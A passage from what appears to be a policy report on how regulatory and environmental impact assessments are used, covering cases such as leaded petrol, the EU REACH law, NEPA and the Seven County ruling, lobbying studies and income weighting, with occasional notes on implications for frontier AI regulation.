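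Symbolic use was often quite open. An official who worked on Britain's National Lottery Bill said the policy was "pretty much the done deal" before the assessment took place. For an EU measure on migration, officials wrote the proposal and the assessment side by side and adjusted them to keep them consistent. But an assessment that begins as a formality can still be useful. Three of the 17 symbolic cases also involved some learning. In one, on working hours in road transport, officials who had to estimate costs and benefits found that they had overestimated the number of drivers affected.

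Political use of assessments sometimes helped the weaker side. The car industry dominated an EU debate about design rights until an impact assessment enabled consumer associations to take part. Officials in the Commission's environment department used an assessment of environmental health policy to defend their choices against stronger departments, such as the one for enterprise. These cases count against the view that assessments only serve dominant groups, although a group that gets a hearing may still lose. In the design rights debate, people on different sides later used the evidence mainly to silence their opponents.

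*The Many Uses of Regulatory Impact Assessment* (Dunlop, Maggetti and colleagues, 2012), the published version of the study, covers 31 cases instead of 32 and renames the categories, but its results are similar. *Regulatory Process, Regulatory Reform, and the Quality of Regulatory Impact Analysis* (Ellig and Fike, 2013) reports that about half of the assessments were perfunctory and about 40% improved officials' understanding of a rule's effects, compared with 53% and 38% in the working paper. The published version fairly stresses that learning was "not so rare", but perfunctory use was still more common. Most of the EU cases come from the first years of the Commission's system, before the review board existed, so they may make today's practice look worse than it is.

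### Lead in petrol

The best-known American success is the tightening of limits on lead in petrol under Ronald Reagan. His administration wanted less regulation and, when it took office in 1981, planned to remove the limits, but it ended up making them much stricter. Christopher DeMuth, who oversaw the review of the rule at the White House budget office, later said that "a very fine piece of analysis" had persuaded everyone that lead was far more harmful than they had thought.

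A first analysis found that the benefits of a stricter limit exceeded the costs by so much that the government quickly ordered a more detailed one. The final analysis, published in 1985, followed lead from the exhaust pipe into people's blood, estimated the illnesses it caused there, and put a money value on them. It also counted damage to cars. Hahn and Tetlock give these estimates, in 1983 dollars:

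| Effect of the stricter limit | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Lower blood pressure in adults, and so less illness, lost work and early death | more than 18 |
| Less wear on exhausts and spark plugs, and fewer oil changes | about 3 |
| Less medical care and remedial teaching for children | almost 2 |
| Less pollution from drivers putting leaded petrol in cars built for unleaded | about 0.6 |
| Cost to refiners | less than 2 |

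Lower blood pressure accounted for most of the estimated benefit, and it was the obvious estimate for an opponent to challenge. The other benefits alone came to about $5.6 billion, more than twice the cost, so the conclusion held even if that estimate was rejected. The conclusion also depended little on how anyone weighed health against money, because savings on car maintenance alone were greater than the cost to refiners.

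The analysis also made the rule cheaper for refiners. Those that cut lead faster than the law required earned credits, which they could sell to slower refiners or save for later. The right to save credits was worth about $200 million by itself.

DeMuth had a professional interest in showing that analysis works. The change of policy is more convincing than his testimony, because the administration had initially wanted the opposite. The lead case is a weaker guide to frontier AI, where the choice of policy can depend on a disputed probability of catastrophe. Economists also cite it so often partly because there are few others like it.

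### The EU chemicals law

The EU's law on the registration, evaluation and authorisation of chemicals (REACH) led to a dispute over both the law and its impact assessments. Under the old rules, companies had to test chemicals introduced since 1981 much more thoroughly than older ones, although the older ones could be just as dangerous. REACH required the industry to provide safety information on about 30,000 chemicals, including the older ones. Environmental groups wanted the information, and manufacturers predicted very high costs.

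The European Commission published its official assessment of the chemicals proposal in 2003, after five years of debate. Meuwese (2010), in *Two cases of impact assessment in environmental lawmaking*, explains that this late start made the assessment precise but left little scope to change the proposal. For example, the Commission dismissed self-regulation because it said chemicals needed full harmonisation, but the assessment was supposed to test whether they did. Most of the major studies put the direct costs at a few billion euros. The Commission gave a figure of about €50 billion over 30 years for the health benefits, but said this was not really an estimate.

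Partial studies already existed, and more followed. In March 2004, under pressure from the chemical industry and the European employers' federation, the Commission agreed to further work on the effects on business. Industry associations hired the consultancy KPMG to do part of this work. A working group that included environmental organisations, trade unions and consumers oversaw the study.

In KPMG's *REACH* (2005), whether a chemical counted as vulnerable could depend on whether companies shared the work of testing and registering it. KPMG classed a chemical as vulnerable if this work would cost a company more than the profits it expected from the chemical, in today's money. For a chemical sold in quantities of 100 to 1,000 tonnes a year, KPMG assumed a cost of about €282,000 for a company acting alone, or €154,000 each for two companies sharing the work. If expected profits were €200,000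 per company, a company acting alone might withdraw the chemical, while two companies sharing the work would keep it.

KPMG also assumed that computer predictions would replace few laboratory tests, because scientists still disagreed about how far to trust the predictions. This assumption raised the estimated cost of testing. The environmental groups WWF and the European Environmental Bureau (EEB) refused to endorse either the testing costs or the method. According to Meuwese, they complained that the study exaggerated the costs and left out benefits to business, and that key material was kept from members outside industry. The complaint about benefits seems overstated, since KPMG's questionnaire had a section on them. But the study did not cover gains to public health, the main reason for the law.

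McLauchlin (2005) reported that KPMG had then reached a conclusion unfavourable to the industry, rejecting the claim that registration costs could drive some low-volume chemicals off the market. WWF, which had withdrawn its support for the study, used the findings to argue that even industry could not show that REACH was bad for business, according to a statement that Pick-upau (2005) republished. A separate Commission study of the newer member states found that costs for individual companies would be moderate even in the worst case.

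The KPMG study weakened one of the main factual claims of the industry that paid for it, but it didn't produce agreement. Meuwese writes that the argument over numbers, process and method hardened after the study was published. National governments used the studies in bargaining, and officials told her that after a certain point the studies no longer mattered. The industry may have gained more from the choice of subject than from any result. By the time legislators were negotiating, discussion had shifted towards direct costs to business. The precautionary principle, the idea that governments may act on a serious danger before they have full proof, had featured in the early proposal but was now conspicuously absent.

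Competing studies on this scale are unusual. Only four of the 32 cases that Dunlop and colleagues examined involved attempts to discredit an assessment. REACH, which was not among them, was an exceptionally large law with well-funded opponents, which makes it a worrying precedent for frontier AI regulation.

### The British company reporting rule

In early 2005 the British government adopted a rule that would have required company directors to publish an Operating and Financial Review, a broader account of the business than the usual financial statements. Environmental groups cared about the rule because the review could include environmental matters. The government's impact assessment explained why investors needed more information and identified a wide range of people the rule would affect.

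Before the rule was due to take effect in 2006, the government announced that it would scrap it to show that it was serious about cutting red tape. The government had consulted only selected business groups about the change.

The campaign group Friends of the Earth applied for judicial review, in which a judge examines whether a public body has acted lawfully. It argued that the government had created a legitimate expectation and then broken it. The government's own assessment helped the group's case because it showed that many more people had an interest in the rule than ministers had consulted. The government gave way, held a further consultation, and agreed to pay the group's legal costs. The company law that Parliament passed at the end of 2006 required more reporting than EU law did, but less than the original rule.

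According to Dunlop and colleagues, ministers ignored the assessment when they decided to scrap the rule, and a separate programme to reduce paperwork had pushed them towards that decision. Friends of the Earth later used the assessment as evidence against the government and won a compromise. It probably couldn't have done so if the government had kept the assessment private or described only the effects on business.

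### When assessments made a difference

Dunlop and colleagues also looked for combinations of conditions that always went with learning. One combination, an early start and the use of outside experts, accounted for about 43% of the learning cases in that analysis. This is weak evidence by itself, because the method tested six yes-or-no conditions, which can combine in 64 ways, so 32 cases will produce some perfect patterns by chance. Simpler counts are consistent with this finding, however. Officials learned in 11 of the 14 cases in which they commissioned outside expertise, while there was less sign of learning in eight of the 14 they handled in-house. But the outside experts usually came from the department's own field, and assessments that used them tended to cover only one kind of effect.

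Ellig and Fike studied 71 US rules and found that agencies produced better analysis, and claimed to use it more, when they had asked the public for information or consulted state and local governments before proposing the rule. Public meetings and advisory committees at that stage showed no such benefit and may have made the analysis worse. Ellig and Fike suggest that these gatherings can let interest groups settle matters among themselves, leaving analysts with less to do.

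Starting an assessment early helps only if the options are still open. British officials assessing a railway rule had to follow guidance that required them to consider whether the government should act at all, although an EU directive had already settled that question. The REACH assessment came after the main choices had been made. The Reagan administration had a strong opinion about lead, but it could still abolish, keep or tighten the limit, and that freedom seems to have mattered more than having an open mind.

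The Commission's figures for 2007 suggest that oversight bodies improve the content of assessments. In Ellig and Fike's data, longer White House reviews also went with better analysis, though officials may simply spend longer on important rules. But oversight may be weakest on contested trade-offs, where frontier AI regulation most needs it. In the European cases, the central oversight unit was typically active when an assessment involved neither trade-offs nor gains for some groups at the expense of others. Dunlop and colleagues suspect that the unit preferred to avoid conflict with the people affected. They also found a second pattern, in which the unit was active when both features were present, along with political attention and a complex issue, but it accounted for only 14% of the cases with an active unit.

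Courts can't easily stay out of a conflict once someone sues. In the United States, they may also be paying more attention to economic analysis. In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the Supreme Court's majority and dissenters agreed that agencies should normally consider costs when the law allows it. European judges had a much smaller role in reviewing assessments when Dunlop and colleagues wrote. Suing also takes money and lawyers, which a small company or a group of users may not have. Friends of the Earth eventually had its legal costs paid, but it first had to risk bearing them itself.

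## Environmental assessment after five decades

Environmental assessment has the longest record of any of these procedures. President Nixon signed the US National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) on 1 January 1970, and by the early 1990s more than 40 countries had programmes of their own. Ortolano and Shepherd (1995), in *Environmental Impact Assessment*, a review of how such programmes worked, found enormous differences in scope and quality. The basic steps are similar, though:

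1. Screening: an official decides whether a project needs a full assessment.
2. Scoping: the agency or developer decides which effects and alternatives to study.
3. Statement: specialists predict the effects, compare the alternatives and suggest ways to reduce the damage.
4. Consultation: other agencies and the public comment, usually on a draft.
5. Decision: the authority approves, changes or rejects the project.

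The official who decides whether a project needs an assessment may also want it built. In Australia between 1975 and 1985, the minister proposing a project decided whether it needed an environmental impact statement, and the national government called for fewer than ten a year, or 4% of the proposals it considered significant. In Brazil, the state of Rio de Janeiro exempted a highway from assessment, partly so that the road would be ready for the 1992 United Nations environment conference.

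Scoping can remove an option before anyone studies it. An agency that assesses a single dam has usually already decided to control floods with dams, so it doesn't consider limiting construction near the river instead. The specialists who write the impact statement rely heavily on professional judgement, and many of their predictions are too vague to check later. Consultation often starts after officials have become attached to a plan. Finally, the authority can usually approve a damaging project if it thinks the economic gains are worth the damage.

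### What assessments change

In the case studies Ortolano and Shepherd reviewed, the most common benefit was mitigation, such as dropping a damaging part of a project, restoring land or creating a replacement habitat. Assessment less often changed a project's location or which alternatives got serious attention. Sponsors see little point in paying for an assessment until they are fairly sure the project will go ahead, and by then they have made the main choices. Few programmes required developers to carry out the mitigation that an assessment recommended, and researchers had seldom checked whether developers did so.

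Case studies can't show how common any of this is, because they aren't a representative sample. Like studies of published regulations, they also miss proposals deterred by the prospect of an assessment.

Assessment may have changed some organisations more than it changed individual projects. During the 1970s, the US Army Corps of Engineers set up environmental units in more than 35 offices and hired several hundred specialists, some of whom learned to stop or alter harmful proposals from within. NEPA and public opposition to the Corps' projects both contributed to these changes. In Kenya and in the Philippines under Ferdinand Marcos, however, development ministries obstructed the environmental units. Ortolano and Shepherd report that sponsors take assessment seriously when someone else, such as an environmental agency or citizens in court, can block a project because of it.

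Cashmore, Bond and Cobb (2007), in *The Contribution of Environmental Assessment to Sustainable Development*, looked for every kind of effect in three English projects: filling unstable old mines, building an offshore wind farm and cleaning up a former chemical weapons site. They analysed the documents and interviewed 29 people, including developers, officials and members of the public. The assessments were large; the one for the mines predicted 476 effects and proposed 217 mitigation measures.

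All three assessments compared many alternatives, but the comparisons had little influence on the designs. The manager of the mines assessment acknowledged that the team had identified its preferred method before bidding for the work. Planning officers said they didn't have time to read all the documents, and local councillors said public opinion was their main concern. The assessments mostly helped with details, such as replacement habitat for the bats that lived in the mines.

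People did learn from the process. Surveys for the wind farm found that the regional population of the common scoter, a sea duck, was about 100 times larger than anyone had thought, which made it internationally important. One resident near the mines spent about 30 hours a week studying the project and European environmental law, and later used that knowledge to dispute a screening decision for an unrelated project. At the weapons site, the campaign group Surfers Against Sewage stopped sending someone to every meeting because it was satisfied with how the developer was handling the problem.

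Cashmore and colleagues attribute much of this to other causes. The developer of the mines project consulted widely because an earlier plan had failed after almost no consultation, and because it needed written consent from every landowner above the mines. The main direct contribution of assessment in all three cases was to make more data public, which mostly helps people with a scientific education. The researchers deliberately chose well-resourced assessments, so ordinary ones may achieve less. Construction had not started on any of the projects, so the study can't show whether the environment benefited.

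A more recent and harsher critique by Bond, Retief and colleagues (2024), *What would environmental impact assessment look like if we started from scratch*, argues that impact statements have become too long for anyone to absorb and that officials use them selectively to defend what they already think. By 2013, British statements for offshore wind farms typically ran to almost 10,000 pages. Bond and colleagues call their paper a "thought piece" based on experience and probably on biases. They propose much shorter assessments, more reliance on legal limits on harm, and a charge on developers to pay for monitoring and managing the results.

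The complaint about length fits what the English planning officers said. Bond and colleagues also suggest that quick intuitive judgements would reduce bias as well as save time, but this has much weaker support. It relies on research suggesting that people become more biased the longer they deliberate, and in the Danish experiments with councillors, extra evidence increased bias only in some conditions. Their scheme would also rely mainly on legal limits for protection, which is why they recommend it only for the minority of countries that already enforce strong environmental laws.

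### Money, framing and the people affected

Developers often hire the consultants who assess their projects, which gives the consultants a reason not to upset them. *Sociology and Environmental Impact Assessment* lists the bias and circulation of consultants among the subjects sociologists should study. A good test of this bias would have two teams assess the same project, only one of them paid by the developer, and compare the results.

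A dispute in Taiwan came fairly close to being resolved by assessment. A proposed dam on the Liwu River would have destroyed a treasured landscape, and its assessment gave the loss of scenery a numerical score, which opponents ridiculed. After a second, independent assessment and a new review of the dam's economics, the project stopped, and the area became a national park. The opponents got everything they wanted, though the new economic figures may have mattered as much as the new assessment.

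Developers can also pay for public participation. In the English mines case, the developer funded a community association whose aim was to let residents "speak with one voice". The developer saw it as a way to stop a minority of opponents from appearing to have broad support. One minority view was that the bats mattered. Because the association also relied partly on the developer's newsletter to publicise its work, it could not be too critical of the developer.

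Consultation on the wind farm made less difference. National departments made the decision with little public access, although local and expert knowledge conflicted on several points. Fishermen and yachtsmen concluded that the developer or the officials had fallen short of their moral standards. The wider public seemed fairly indifferent at the time, so the case did not test how consultation affects determined opponents.

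A Canadian case is closer to such a test. The government has a constitutional duty to consult Indigenous peoples about projects that may affect their rights, but the duty gives them no general veto. Bond and colleagues cite Pimenova's 2021 study of a controversial resource project, in which the government's reasoning stayed the same throughout. She argues that the government controlled the consultation so that arguments for its own position would prevail. If she is right, more meetings or longer comment periods would not have helped, because the government both ran the consultation and judged the result.

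Statistical evidence on the effect of public comments is also discouraging. *How does stakeholder involvement affect environmental impact assessment?* used software to compare draft and final US statements on energy and water projects, and found no substantive change in emphasis after the public had commented. This measure is crude, since an agency could move a pipeline away from someone's well without changing how much of the statement is about water.

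*Environmental assessment as an institution of liberal democracy* (Nooteboom, 2019) makes the best case that assessment still helps weaker groups. Under a United Nations convention, citizens have a right to be informed before a decision, to express their views and to receive reasons afterwards. Nooteboom argues that these rights make it harder for a government to manipulate the facts, which shifts some power to minorities and to people concerned about future generations. He proposes that an independent authority approve the factual part of a government's justification and that politicians make the value judgements. He works for the Dutch commission on environmental assessment and offers little data for his argument. The Liwu dam fits it well, but the Canadian case shows that the rights achieve little if a government can satisfy them without changing its reasoning.

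Aid agencies can impose assessment where a government has not, but they have interests too. *The mediation of environmental assessment's influence* studied a World Bank trial of policy-level assessment in Dhaka, Bangladesh. Political power both helped and limited the assessment's influence, and the study suggests that the Bank was also protecting its position as a leading authority on development.

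### Length, delay and lawsuits

Developers make the opposite complaint, that well-resourced opponents use assessment to block things society needs, such as housing and clean energy. American environmental impact statements average more than 1,000 pages, according to the Center for Growth and Opportunity, and those for solar and wind projects are the longest.

The White House Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ) found that environmental impact statements finished between 2010 and 2018 took a mean of 4.5 years and a median of 3.5 (CEQ 2020). CEQ's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025) gives a median of 2.2 years for those finished in 2024. Comparing the two medians overstates the fall, because the earlier one covers the time to the agency's formal decision and the later one only the time to the final statement. Measured to the final statement in both years, the median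 fell by 28% between 2020 and 2024, from about 3.1 years to 2.2.

Ruple, Pleune and Heiny estimate that 1% of the roughly 50,000 NEPA decisions made each year need a full environmental impact statement. Lawsuits seem even rarer. Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) cites a survey of 1,499 federal court cases that found opponents sued over only one in 450 decisions between 2001 and 2013, and notes that agencies win most cases.

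The one-in-450 figure probably understates the risk of a lawsuit for a large project. The survey found about 115 cases a year, and CEQ's *EIS Timelines Report* (2025) covers 1,903 full statements over 15 years, or about 127 a year. Many of the lawsuits concern shorter reviews, but if even a modest fraction concern full statements, opponents challenge a much larger share of full statements than one in 450. Agencies may also write longer statements to protect themselves from lawsuits that never come.

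Clean energy projects are among those delayed. ACORE's *Permitting Comments for Senate Environment and Public Works Committee*, from a renewable energy trade group, says that 32% of projects in a federal programme for large infrastructure had taken longer than 4.5 years, and that half of those were transmission lines. The Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group that defends regulation, replies that environmental review is rarely the main cause of delay. Both could be right, because a typical federal decision is very different from approving a long transmission line. A review may also cause less delay than its length suggests, since the developer may be waiting for money or other permits anyway. Housing disputes in the United States arise mostly under state laws, many of them modelled on NEPA, so the federal figures are of little use for understanding them.

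### The Seven County ruling

In 2020 a group of seven Utah counties applied to build an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil from the Uinta Basin to the national rail network. The Surface Transportation Board, which approves new railways, held six public meetings on its draft environmental impact statement, received more than 1,900 comments and published a final statement of over 3,600 pages. The Board mentioned the extra drilling and refining that the railway might cause but didn't analyse them fully, because it had no power over either. It approved the line in December 2021. Eagle County, Colorado, and several environmental groups sued, and in 2023 an appeals court cancelled the approval because the Board hadn't fully analysed those effects.

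On 29 May 2025 the Supreme Court reversed the decision by eight votes to none. Writing for five of the justices, Kavanaugh (2025), in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, called NEPA "a procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock". His opinion makes four main points:

- An agency must prepare an adequate report, but NEPA doesn't tell it how much weight to give the environment.
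- Courts must defer to an agency's reasonable choices about which effects to study, in how much detail and against which alternatives.
- An agency need not study the effects of separate projects, especially ones it does not regulate.
- A flawed statement doesn't necessarily cancel an approval, unless there is reason to think that a better one might have changed the decision.

The other three justices agreed with the result for narrower reasons. They thought the Board had no legal power to reject the railway over the drilling and refining, so it didn't need to study them further.

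Kavanaugh also wrote that lawsuits had turned a modest requirement into a tool for blocking railways, wind farms, housing and data centres. Richard Lazarus, an environmental law scholar, objected that Kavanaugh cited nothing for this account and had "made it up" (Michigan Public, 2025). This is a little unfair, because the opinion cites a Chamber of Commerce brief for its examples of clean energy projects. But a business lobby's brief is weak evidence for a claim about the whole economy, and the opinion doesn't discuss how few decisions end up in court.

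Columbia Law School reads the ruling narrowly. Agencies that manage public land have wide authority over drilling, so courts could still require them to study the emissions from the oil they allow companies to extract. In *Deference Is King, Downstream Effects Are Dead Post-Seven County*, Marotta expects more projects to go ahead even when a court finds a mistake, which he calls "a big win for industry". Since the ruling, lower courts have generally been very deferential to agencies, according to National Law Review's *Recent Years Have Seen Major Shifts to the NEPA Landscape* (2026). It is still unclear whether this has led to more building. In *Seven County's Legacy Still Unwritten A Year Later*, Goldberg (2026) reported that cautious businesses had left the ruling's effect untested.

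Opponents can still win when an agency skips the assessment. In March 2026 a federal judge temporarily stopped the government from turning a Maryland warehouse into an immigration detention centre because the government had prepared neither a full statement nor a shorter assessment. National Law Review's *NEPA in the News* (2026) describes that case and a harder one in Montana, where environmental groups are challenging a coal mine expansion that the government approved without publishing a draft statement. Because courts defer to agencies on what a statement contains, opponents have more reason to challenge an agency's decision about whether a review is needed. Waters (2026), in *How Federal Courts Set the Scope of NEPA review*, describes a case argued in October over whether renewing a hazardous waste permit requires a review at all.

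Experts inside government also have less room to object. In June 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency told its staff to limit their comments on other agencies' environmental impact statements to matters within its own legal powers, according to National Law Review's *What You Should Know About EPA's Recent Actions* (2026). Previously, its reviewers could comment on any environmental effect they had the expertise to judge.

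### Disclosure without a required outcome

Under NEPA, an agency can report severe damage, approve the project anyway and comply fully with the law. The report affects the outcome only if someone else can use it, such as a court, voters, a regulator with separate powers or dissenting staff within the agency. For opponents of a project, the most useful leverage was often the threat of delay. Opponents of the Uinta Basin Railway lost at the Supreme Court, but construction still hadn't begun when it ruled, more than three years after the Surface Transportation Board approved the project. Transmission lines face the same threat, so weakening it helps clean energy developers as well as oil developers.

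The ruling also gives more power to whoever sets the scope. If each agency studies only what it controls, one can leave out the drilling, another the railway and a third the refinery, and no agency has to assess their combined effects.

NEPA binds federal agencies, so the ruling doesn't govern what AI companies must assess under other laws. But a developer of open-weight models could use its reasoning to argue that what others build with a model is a separate project outside the developer's control. A legislature that wants those uses assessed would be wise to name them in the statute. If it also wants the assessment to limit harm, it could set an acceptable-risk threshold and forbid the release of models that exceed it, much as Bond and colleagues would rely on legal limits for pollution. Legislators would then have to argue openly about how much risk to accept, which they can avoid when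 the law only requires disclosure.

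## Who takes part and whose gains are counted

Officials rarely set the scope of an assessment alone. Companies and campaign groups send them data, meet them and comment on their drafts, and in the United States much of this contact leaves a public record. Researchers can use these records to test the theoretical claim that risk assessment favours already powerful groups.

An American agency normally publishes a proposed rule, invites comments from anyone, and then publishes a final rule with its replies. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House budget office, reviews significant rules before publication. Outsiders can lobby at every stage, including before a proposal exists.

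### Comments and early contacts

*A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee 2006) examines almost 1,700 comments on rules from four agencies between 1994 and 2001. Business sent more than 57% of the comments and public-interest groups sent 6%. Business commenters had an important influence on the final rules, but other commenters did not. Business had more influence when it sent a larger share of the comments. These rules drew only about 42 comments each, so the result may not hold for a widely publicized rule on frontier AI.

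Wagner, Barnes and Peters (2011), in *Rulemaking in the Shade*, followed 90 rules on toxic air pollution that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued between 1994 and 2009. They used the agency's logs to count contacts from the earliest drafts onwards.

| | Industry | Public-interest groups |
|---|---|---|
| Informal contacts per rule before the proposal | 84 | 0.7 |
| Formal comments per rule | 35 | 2.4 |
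| Share of rules on which the group commented | 100% | 48% |

Wagner and colleagues report that industry had at least 170 informal contacts with the EPA before the proposal for every one by public-interest groups, although the averages in the table imply about 120. By either figure, public-interest groups were almost absent while the EPA was drafting.

The EPA had practical reasons to talk to industry, because it had to base its limits on the best-performing plants and the companies knew how those plants worked. In an earlier study of EPA rules, a corporate official described spending nine months on a 300-page document that included a draft regulation, and submitting it before the agency had really begun. Frontier AI developers have a similar advantage, since they know more about their unreleased models than any regulator does.

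To measure influence, law students coded the significant comments that the EPA discussed in each final rule. The average rule had 22 such comments, and the EPA made changes in response to 13 of them. Of those changes, 83% weakened the rule, usually by removing a requirement. The agency rejected about a third of the requests to weaken a rule and more than half of the requests to strengthen one.

Unequal participation seems to have mattered more than unequal treatment. Judging by the averages, each rule drew roughly 16 requests to weaken it and six to strengthen it. If the EPA had accepted two-thirds of each kind, about 74% of the changes would still have weakened the rules. If each side had made 11 requests and the EPA had accepted each side's requests at the actual rates, about 64% would have.

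This calculation depends on the coding, which is weak in places. The coders assumed that industry wanted every change that weakened a rule, often disagreed about which changes favoured public-interest groups, and couldn't reliably separate large changes from small ones. Wagner and colleagues also consider whether the EPA proposed very strict limits because it expected industry to push back. If so, the agency had planned some of the weakening.

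Public-interest groups had more success in getting the EPA to act at all, which a count of comments alone would not show. The agency issued 66 of the 90 rules under court orders after lawsuits over missed deadlines, and environmental groups probably brought most or all of those lawsuits. Toxic emissions from large industrial sources had been effectively unregulated before 1990, so even a weakened rule was a gain for people living nearby.

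### Lobbying during White House review

Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, studied the White House budget office's review of final rules, the last stage before publication. Outside groups lobbied on only 126 of the 1,526 final rules that the office reviewed between January 2005 and June 2011. For 119 of those 126, they used plagiarism software to compare each rule's text before and after the review. The median rule changed by 11%.

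Each additional group that lobbied was associated with 0.6 percentage points more change, and each meeting attended only by industry with 2.3 points more. The estimate for meetings attended only by public-interest groups was larger, at 5.0 points, but much less precise (95% confidence interval about −1.4 to 11.4) and not statistically significant. Haeder and Yackee conclude that these groups don't seem to have the same influence, but with an interval that wide, the data can't show that a public-interest meeting achieved less than an industry one.

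The software measures how much a text changed but not who benefited, so Haeder and Yackee add two examples of well-organised groups, one representing business and the other judges. Drug industry groups lobbied on a rule that would end the use of certain chemicals in inhalers. One of them asked for more time for an asthma drug, and the final rule gave the drug an extra year. A union of judges who hear social security cases opposed a rule limiting their control over hearings. The final version turned a compulsory scheduling programme into a three-year pilot and dropped a minimum number of cases per year.

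By contrast, Balla, Deets and Maltzman found little evidence in 2011 that lobbying the budget office generally changes rules, according to Haeder and Yackee. The finding covers lobbying as a whole, so it doesn't rule out an advantage for industry on particular rules.

The two studies probably reached different results mainly because they measured change differently. Balla and colleagues used the budget office's record of whether a rule had changed, which counts a corrected comma the same as a rewritten requirement. If 90% of rules change during review whether or not anyone lobbies, this measure will show no effect, even if the changes to lobbied rules are ten times as large. Haeder and Yackee's measure would detect that difference. It could also detect differences that lobbying didn't cause, because groups may choose to lobby on rules that were likely to change anyway. Haeder and Yackee adjusted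 for the kinds of rule that attract lobbyists, but they describe their result as an association that may not be causal.

Sources disagree less about who attends OIRA's meetings. Industry accounted for 65% of participants and public-interest groups for 12%, according to the Center for Progressive Reform's *New Research Affirms that Corporate Interest Lobbying at OIRA Holds Sway*. In The Regulatory Review's *OIRA and the Public*, a former OIRA official accepts that well over half the visitors on environmental rules come from industry, but calls the charge of capture "baseless" and points out that the office will meet anyone who asks. Cattaneo (2022), in *Influenced or Influencer?*, adds that OIRA discloses its outside contacts better than almost any other federal agency. This openness mainly helps those who know a review is under way and can afford to send someone.

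Weaker groups can improve their chances by finding allies. The political scientist Maraam Dwidar found that agencies are especially responsive to coalitions that combine different kinds of organisation, according to the Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy*. Allies in Congress help too, but *Policy Influence*, a study of public pressure campaigns, finds that legislators disproportionately side with coalitions led by business and other private interests.

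### Whether analyses show who gains and who loses

People who never attend a meeting could still benefit from an analysis that showed what they stood to gain or lose. In *Attention to Distribution in U.S. Regulatory Analyses*, Robinson, Hammitt and Zeckhauser (2016) looked for this information in the analyses of 24 major American rules that aimed to reduce health risks and that the White House budget office reviewed between late 2009 and 2013.

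Only three of the analyses, all for air pollution rules, estimated how the reduction in health risks would be shared between advantaged and disadvantaged groups. None showed how the costs would fall on people with different incomes, or what company owners would lose, so it was impossible to tell whether any of the rules favoured the rich. Economic theory suggests that some might, because a pollution rule can raise electricity prices, and poor households spend a larger share of their budgets on electricity.

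Most of the analyses did report costs to small businesses, because a separate law requires agencies to assess them. A similar duty could lead regulators to report costs to small AI developers. Agencies may have left out the other effects because they lacked data or because identifying the losers would create opposition. Robinson and colleagues couldn't tell which reason mattered more, since agency staff would not discuss the subject on the record.

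*How Well Do Governments Assess the Distributional Impacts of Policy?* (Cecot, Hahn and Imamoglu, 2026) found similar gaps in a much larger sample from 2016 to 2020.

| | US | UK | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyses in the sample | 200 | 489 | 218 |
| Examined effects on a social group | 17 | 28 | 15 |
| Calculated a group's net benefit | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Used distributional weights | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Both American analyses with a net benefit concerned the same rule on methane from oil and gas wells on tribal lands, first its adoption and then its withdrawal. The European one concerned workers' exposure to carcinogens.

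The American total of 17 may be too low, because Cecot and colleagues closely examined only 45 analyses, all of which put money values on at least some costs and benefits. Of those, 17 (38%) looked at effects on a social group. The share was also 38% (8 of 21) in the first two years of the Biden administration, which had made fairness a priority. Seven of those eight discussed environmental justice, compared with five of the earlier 17, but none calculated whether a group would gain overall.

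The larger gap is in the analysis of costs. In *An Equity Blindspot*, Cecot finds that agencies pay very little attention to who bears a rule's costs. An analysis that reports cleaner air in a poor district but leaves out higher prices there can make a rule look fairer than it is.

### Income weights in official guidance

In November 2023 the White House budget office revised Circular A-4, its guidance on regulatory analysis. For the first time, the circular suggested that agencies could give more weight to gains and losses for people with low incomes. The reasoning is that an extra dollar usually matters more to a poor person than to a rich one. A standard formula is

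weight = (typical income ÷ group's income)ᵉ

where e measures how quickly the value of extra money falls as income rises. Britain has used weights of this kind for longer, and its guidance sets e at 1.3. On that figure, a dollar counts as about $2.46 for someone with half the typical income and about $0.41 for someone with twice the typical income.

An AI rule might bring $100 million in benefits to people with twice the typical income and cost people with half the typical income $60 million. Without weights, its net benefit is $40 million. With weights at e = 1.3, the benefits count as $41 million and the costs as $148 million, for a net loss of $107 million. The result turns negative once e is above about 0.37. The decision here therefore depends on whether to use weights at all, since the result is negative whether e is 1 or 1.3.

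Cordes (2026), in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, objects that a weighted total confuses a rule's efficiency with its fairness. Cordes, who reviewed the draft guidance for the government, would publish an unweighted total with a separate account of who gains and who loses, and leave the weighting to politicians. Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit-cost analysis is practical and effective* defends weights as feasible for many agencies and as a way to overcome a bias against people with low incomes. An unweighted total also involves a judgement, because it counts everyone's dollar equally. Publishing both totals would let readers see how much the result depends on that judgement.

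British experience with weighting gains by income is a weaker precedent than American officials suggested when they cited two decades of it. Four of the five British analyses that used such weights concerned help with energy bills or a higher minimum wage, policies meant to move money to people with low incomes. One of the energy bill analyses gave a weight of 5.3 to each pound received by the poorest tenth of households and 0.3 to each pound received by the richest tenth.

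The minimum-wage analyses weighted workers' gains but not employers' costs. In 2020, this produced a benefit of £2 billion against a cost of £1.7 billion. The analysis also assumed that the increase would cause no significant job losses, and weighting can't correct for losses that an analysis leaves out.

The American guidance on income weights was in effect only briefly. It applied to proposed rules from 1 March 2024 and to most final rules from 1 January 2025, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (2023). The Trump administration withdrew it that same month, and agencies returned to the 2003 version, which still asks for a separate description of how benefits and costs fall on different groups but doesn't provide for income weights. President Trump also revoked the order behind the 2023 revision. Under that order, officials had set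 up new ways to involve a more representative public, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Rescind EO 14094 Modernizing Regulatory Review*.

In January 2026 the EPA said it would stop putting a money value on the health benefits of cutting air pollution while it looked for better methods, because the figures suggested too much certainty. It will still estimate the reduction in emissions. Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) points out that the Clean Air Act doesn't generally require the agency to weigh costs against health benefits in money, so the change doesn't alter the law. But if industry's costs remain in dollars and the health benefits do not, any total will leave out the gains to people who breathe the air. Publishing a range of values would show the uncertainty while still counting those gains.

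### Applying the tests to AI rules

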